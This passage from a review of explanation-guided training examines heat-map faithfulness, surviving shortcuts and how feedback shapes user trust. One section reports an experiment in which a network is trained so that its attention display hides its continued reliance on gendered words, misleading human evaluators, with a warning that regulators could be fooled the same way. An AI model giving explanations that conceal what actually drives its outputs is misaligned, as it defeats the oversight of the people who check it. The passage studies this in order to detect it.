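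Viviano and colleagues conclude that heat maps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation, but they restrict the claim to small medical datasets with large differences between training and test data. On artificial images with a planted marker, overlap and accuracy did rise together. Unfaithful maps may also explain part of the mismatch between overlap and accuracy, since in the VisFIS experiments plausible explanations went with correct answers only when they were faithful. The masks for the heart task were circles that only cut off the edges of the image, so a high overlap there does not mean the network relied on the heart.

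### Hiding a model's use of gender

A map can also improve while the predictions hardly change. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) deliberately produced this result in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained a network to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data in which most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women. They then penalised the network for giving attention to gendered words such as "she" and "Mr".

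| Network | Accuracy (%) | Attention on gendered words (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gendered words removed from the data | 93.3 | – |
| Ordinary training | 96.4 | 50.3 |
| Weaker attention penalty | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Stronger attention penalty | 96.7 | below 0.01 |

The penalised networks stayed about three percentage points more accurate than the network that was not given the gendered words, so they were almost certainly still using those words. The evidence is clearer in a second task, where the labels depended only on the pronouns in a biography. The penalised network classified every test example correctly while giving the pronouns almost no attention. Even when the researchers set that attention to zero after training, accuracy stayed above 99%, because earlier layers had already copied the pronoun information into the representations of neighbouring words.

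Three graduate students then looked at 50 biographies from each network, with the words highlighted by attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the penalised network's. When asked whether the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, they gave the ordinary network an average of 3.00 out of 4 and the penalised one 2.67. Three people are too few to estimate how often such a display would fool users, but they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

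The penalty in this experiment is an explanation penalty whose mask is the gendered words. An honest annotator who marked the same words as irrelevant could end up with the same network. A sanity check that compared explanations would miss the problem. The method would pass because real marks would drive attention away from gendered words and random marks mostly would not. Researchers could reveal the problem only by comparing accuracy on biographies where gender no longer predicts the profession.

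The same weakness affects penalties that were not designed to deceive. Friedrich and colleagues found that a correction reliably improves only the kind of explanation map used in training. They also found that on the ISIC19 lesion images, the maps improved but accuracy did not.

### Shortcuts that a correction leaves in place

An accuracy test can also miss a surviving shortcut. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, added a circle, triangle or square to photographs of three dog breeds, one shape per breed. They tested each network on photographs with the matching shape, with no shape, and with another breed's shape.

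Besides RRR, they tried GAIN, which trains on GradCAM maps, and their own method, ISNet. ISNet penalises the background in maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score back through the network to the pixels. The results are F1 scores averaged over the breeds.

| Training | Matching shape | No shape | Wrong shape |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
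| GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| RRR | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

RRR helped the network learn something about the dogs, but the test with wrong shapes showed that the network still followed the shape when there was one. A researcher who ran only the test without shapes would wrongly conclude that RRR had removed the shortcut, because its score there was very close to the 0.556 of a network trained on photographs without any shapes. RRR could therefore beat random masks on that test, pass the check, and remain unsafe wherever the shortcut misleads. ISNet's scores barely differ across the tests, which suggests that a correction can remove a planted shortcut completely. Bassi and colleagues did not test any method with random masks.

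The experimenters knew which shortcut to test because they had planted it. A dermatologist who checks only the marked patches learns nothing about whether the classifier relies on rulers, dark corners or anything else that nobody marked, and the interactive loop can make such gaps harder to see. In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call this problem "narrative bias". They built a dataset with 100 red points in 25 small clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. A classifier trained on about ten examples had learned only a few of the red clusters and misclassified the others with high confidence. It selected points for labelling where it was uncertain, so they stayed near the clusters it had already learned. A person who saw only those points would watch the predictions and explanations improve and might assume that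 the classifier worked everywhere.

One proposal is to show the person a summary of the whole model and let them choose the examples. In a simulation, this method found clusters that the usual questions missed. However, the simulated user could reliably spot errors, and a summary of a large network might be too rough to reveal them.

### How explanations change what people believe

Teso and Kersting used a small questionnaire to test whether explanations affect trust. 17 students watched a model learn to classify tiny black-and-white images over five rounds. The correct rule was that both top corners had to be white. Each student saw three sessions that differed only in their explanations. In every session, the predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The table shows how many of the 17 students answered "yes" to each question.

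| Explanations | Does it classify correctly? | Has it learned the right rule? | Check ten more images? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Correct by the end | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Wrong to the end | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The students lost most of their confidence when they saw explanations of the wrong rule, even though the predictions were the same. Teso and Kersting take this as evidence that explanations adjust trust appropriately. That would be true if the explanations were faithful, but the students had no way to check whether they were. A display like the one in the gender experiment would presumably raise their trust just as effectively.

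The annotator in the questionnaire also gave the machine only labels and never corrected an explanation. The answers therefore show how people react to explanations, but not whether correcting explanations makes them trust a model more.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) suggest one partial safeguard in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*. Their system withholds a prediction when a second model classifies the explanation for it as poor, based on human ratings of plausibility and automatic measures of faithfulness and stability. The automatic measures matter because a person who finds an explanation convincing has no reason to rate it low.

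### Whether people notice ignored feedback

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied people who did correct a system. They showed 153 online workers 90 photographs with boxes around supposed faces, 18 of them with errors. In half of the conditions, they asked workers to fix the boxes and told them that the system would learn from their corrections during a 45-second pause between rounds. The other workers only reported whether each result was right. The researchers had made all the boxes by hand in advance, so the corrections had no effect.

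The workers who fixed boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Asking people for corrections can therefore lower their trust, contrary to the idea that giving them control builds it. The researchers suggest that people remember errors more easily after fixing them.

The workers who made corrections also rated how much they agreed that the system correctly used their input. Agreement was higher when accuracy rose from 70% to 90% than when it stayed at 80%. A method that fails the sanity check would create a very similar situation. The model would improve after each round of feedback for unrelated reasons, and the person would believe their feedback had caused the improvement. Even someone who studied the predictions carefully would not notice the mistake, because they never see the model that random marks would have produced.

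Newer experiments confirm that people are poor judges of whether a system is learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, again used systems that ignored all feedback, this time with accuracy fixed at 80%. In the face task, workers told that the system was updating gave it a slightly positive average rating, 4.71 out of 7, for whether it used their feedback correctly. Yet the average estimate of the system's accuracy across all the workers was lower after the third round than after the first.

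Two further experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most. Some participants could replace those words with their own choices, much like the feedback in explanation-based training. Both the 144 online workers and the 94 computer science students raised their estimates of the program's accuracy over the three rounds. The students also rated the highlighted words as more relevant by the end, though the program had not changed. The researchers varied the order of the passages for the students, so an easy final round cannot explain the result.

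However, the apparent improvement was similar among participants who gave no feedback and had no reason to think the program was learning. They may have got used to how it worked. The level of feedback had no significant effect on trust in any of the three experiments, although according to the abstract, feedback lowered trust in the face task. The claim that subjective tasks protect trust is also uncertain, because the face and text experiments differed in more than subjectivity.

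None of these experiments directly measures how well people can detect ignored feedback. That would require adding a comparison group whose feedback the system used, and asking both groups which kind of system they had. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes a related study in which buttons that supposedly regulated social media content made users feel more in control and more trusting, although the control was illusory.

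Popordanoska and colleagues suggest that the program could warn users when their feedback has little effect on the model. This would detect a mask that the program never read, but it would miss most failures of the sanity check, because random masks can also change a network a great deal. A more useful warning would compare the effect of the user's masks with that of random ones.

### When accuracy is enough

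A method that fails the check may still be a good regulariser, and many useful training techniques improve accuracy for reasons nobody fully understands. If the only goal is to make fewer errors, it makes sense to keep the method as long as the gain holds up over several training runs and on data from the place where the model will be used. The failed check can also save money, because the practitioner can replace the experts' marks with random ones or try a plain regulariser.

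This reasoning depends on the test data. Bassi and colleagues trained networks to detect tuberculosis using X-rays of ill patients from one source and of healthy people from another, a common practice when no single dataset has both. An uncorrected network had an average F1 above 0.985 on test images from the same sources, but only 0.566 on images from elsewhere. RRR scored 0.839 and 0.663 on the same two tests. A practitioner who had only the first test would choose the uncorrected network over RRR, although it did worse on the new images and was not much better than guessing. An artificial test can mislead in the other direction, as VQA-CP did by giving higher scores to any method that made the network less likely to give common answers.

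Accuracy is also not enough if the practitioner expects to correct the model again. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera that leaves a coloured mark on some images. If the original correction worked only by smoothing the network, the dermatologist has no evidence that marking the new shortcut will have any effect. The model is more accurate, but the clinic lacks the control over it that was part of the reason to trust it.

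A method that acts only as a regulariser is hardest to accept when the feedback serves as a record of human oversight. A hospital might keep 500 masks drawn by dermatologists as evidence that experts supervised the model's reasoning. If random masks produce an equally accurate model, the dermatologists' masks show that they did the work, but not that it influenced the diagnoses. Heat maps would not settle the matter, and Pruthi and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use manipulated attention to mislead regulators. The hospital would also need to record the accuracy of the same method with control feedback and the share of diagnoses that change when someone pastes a patch beside a malignant lesion.
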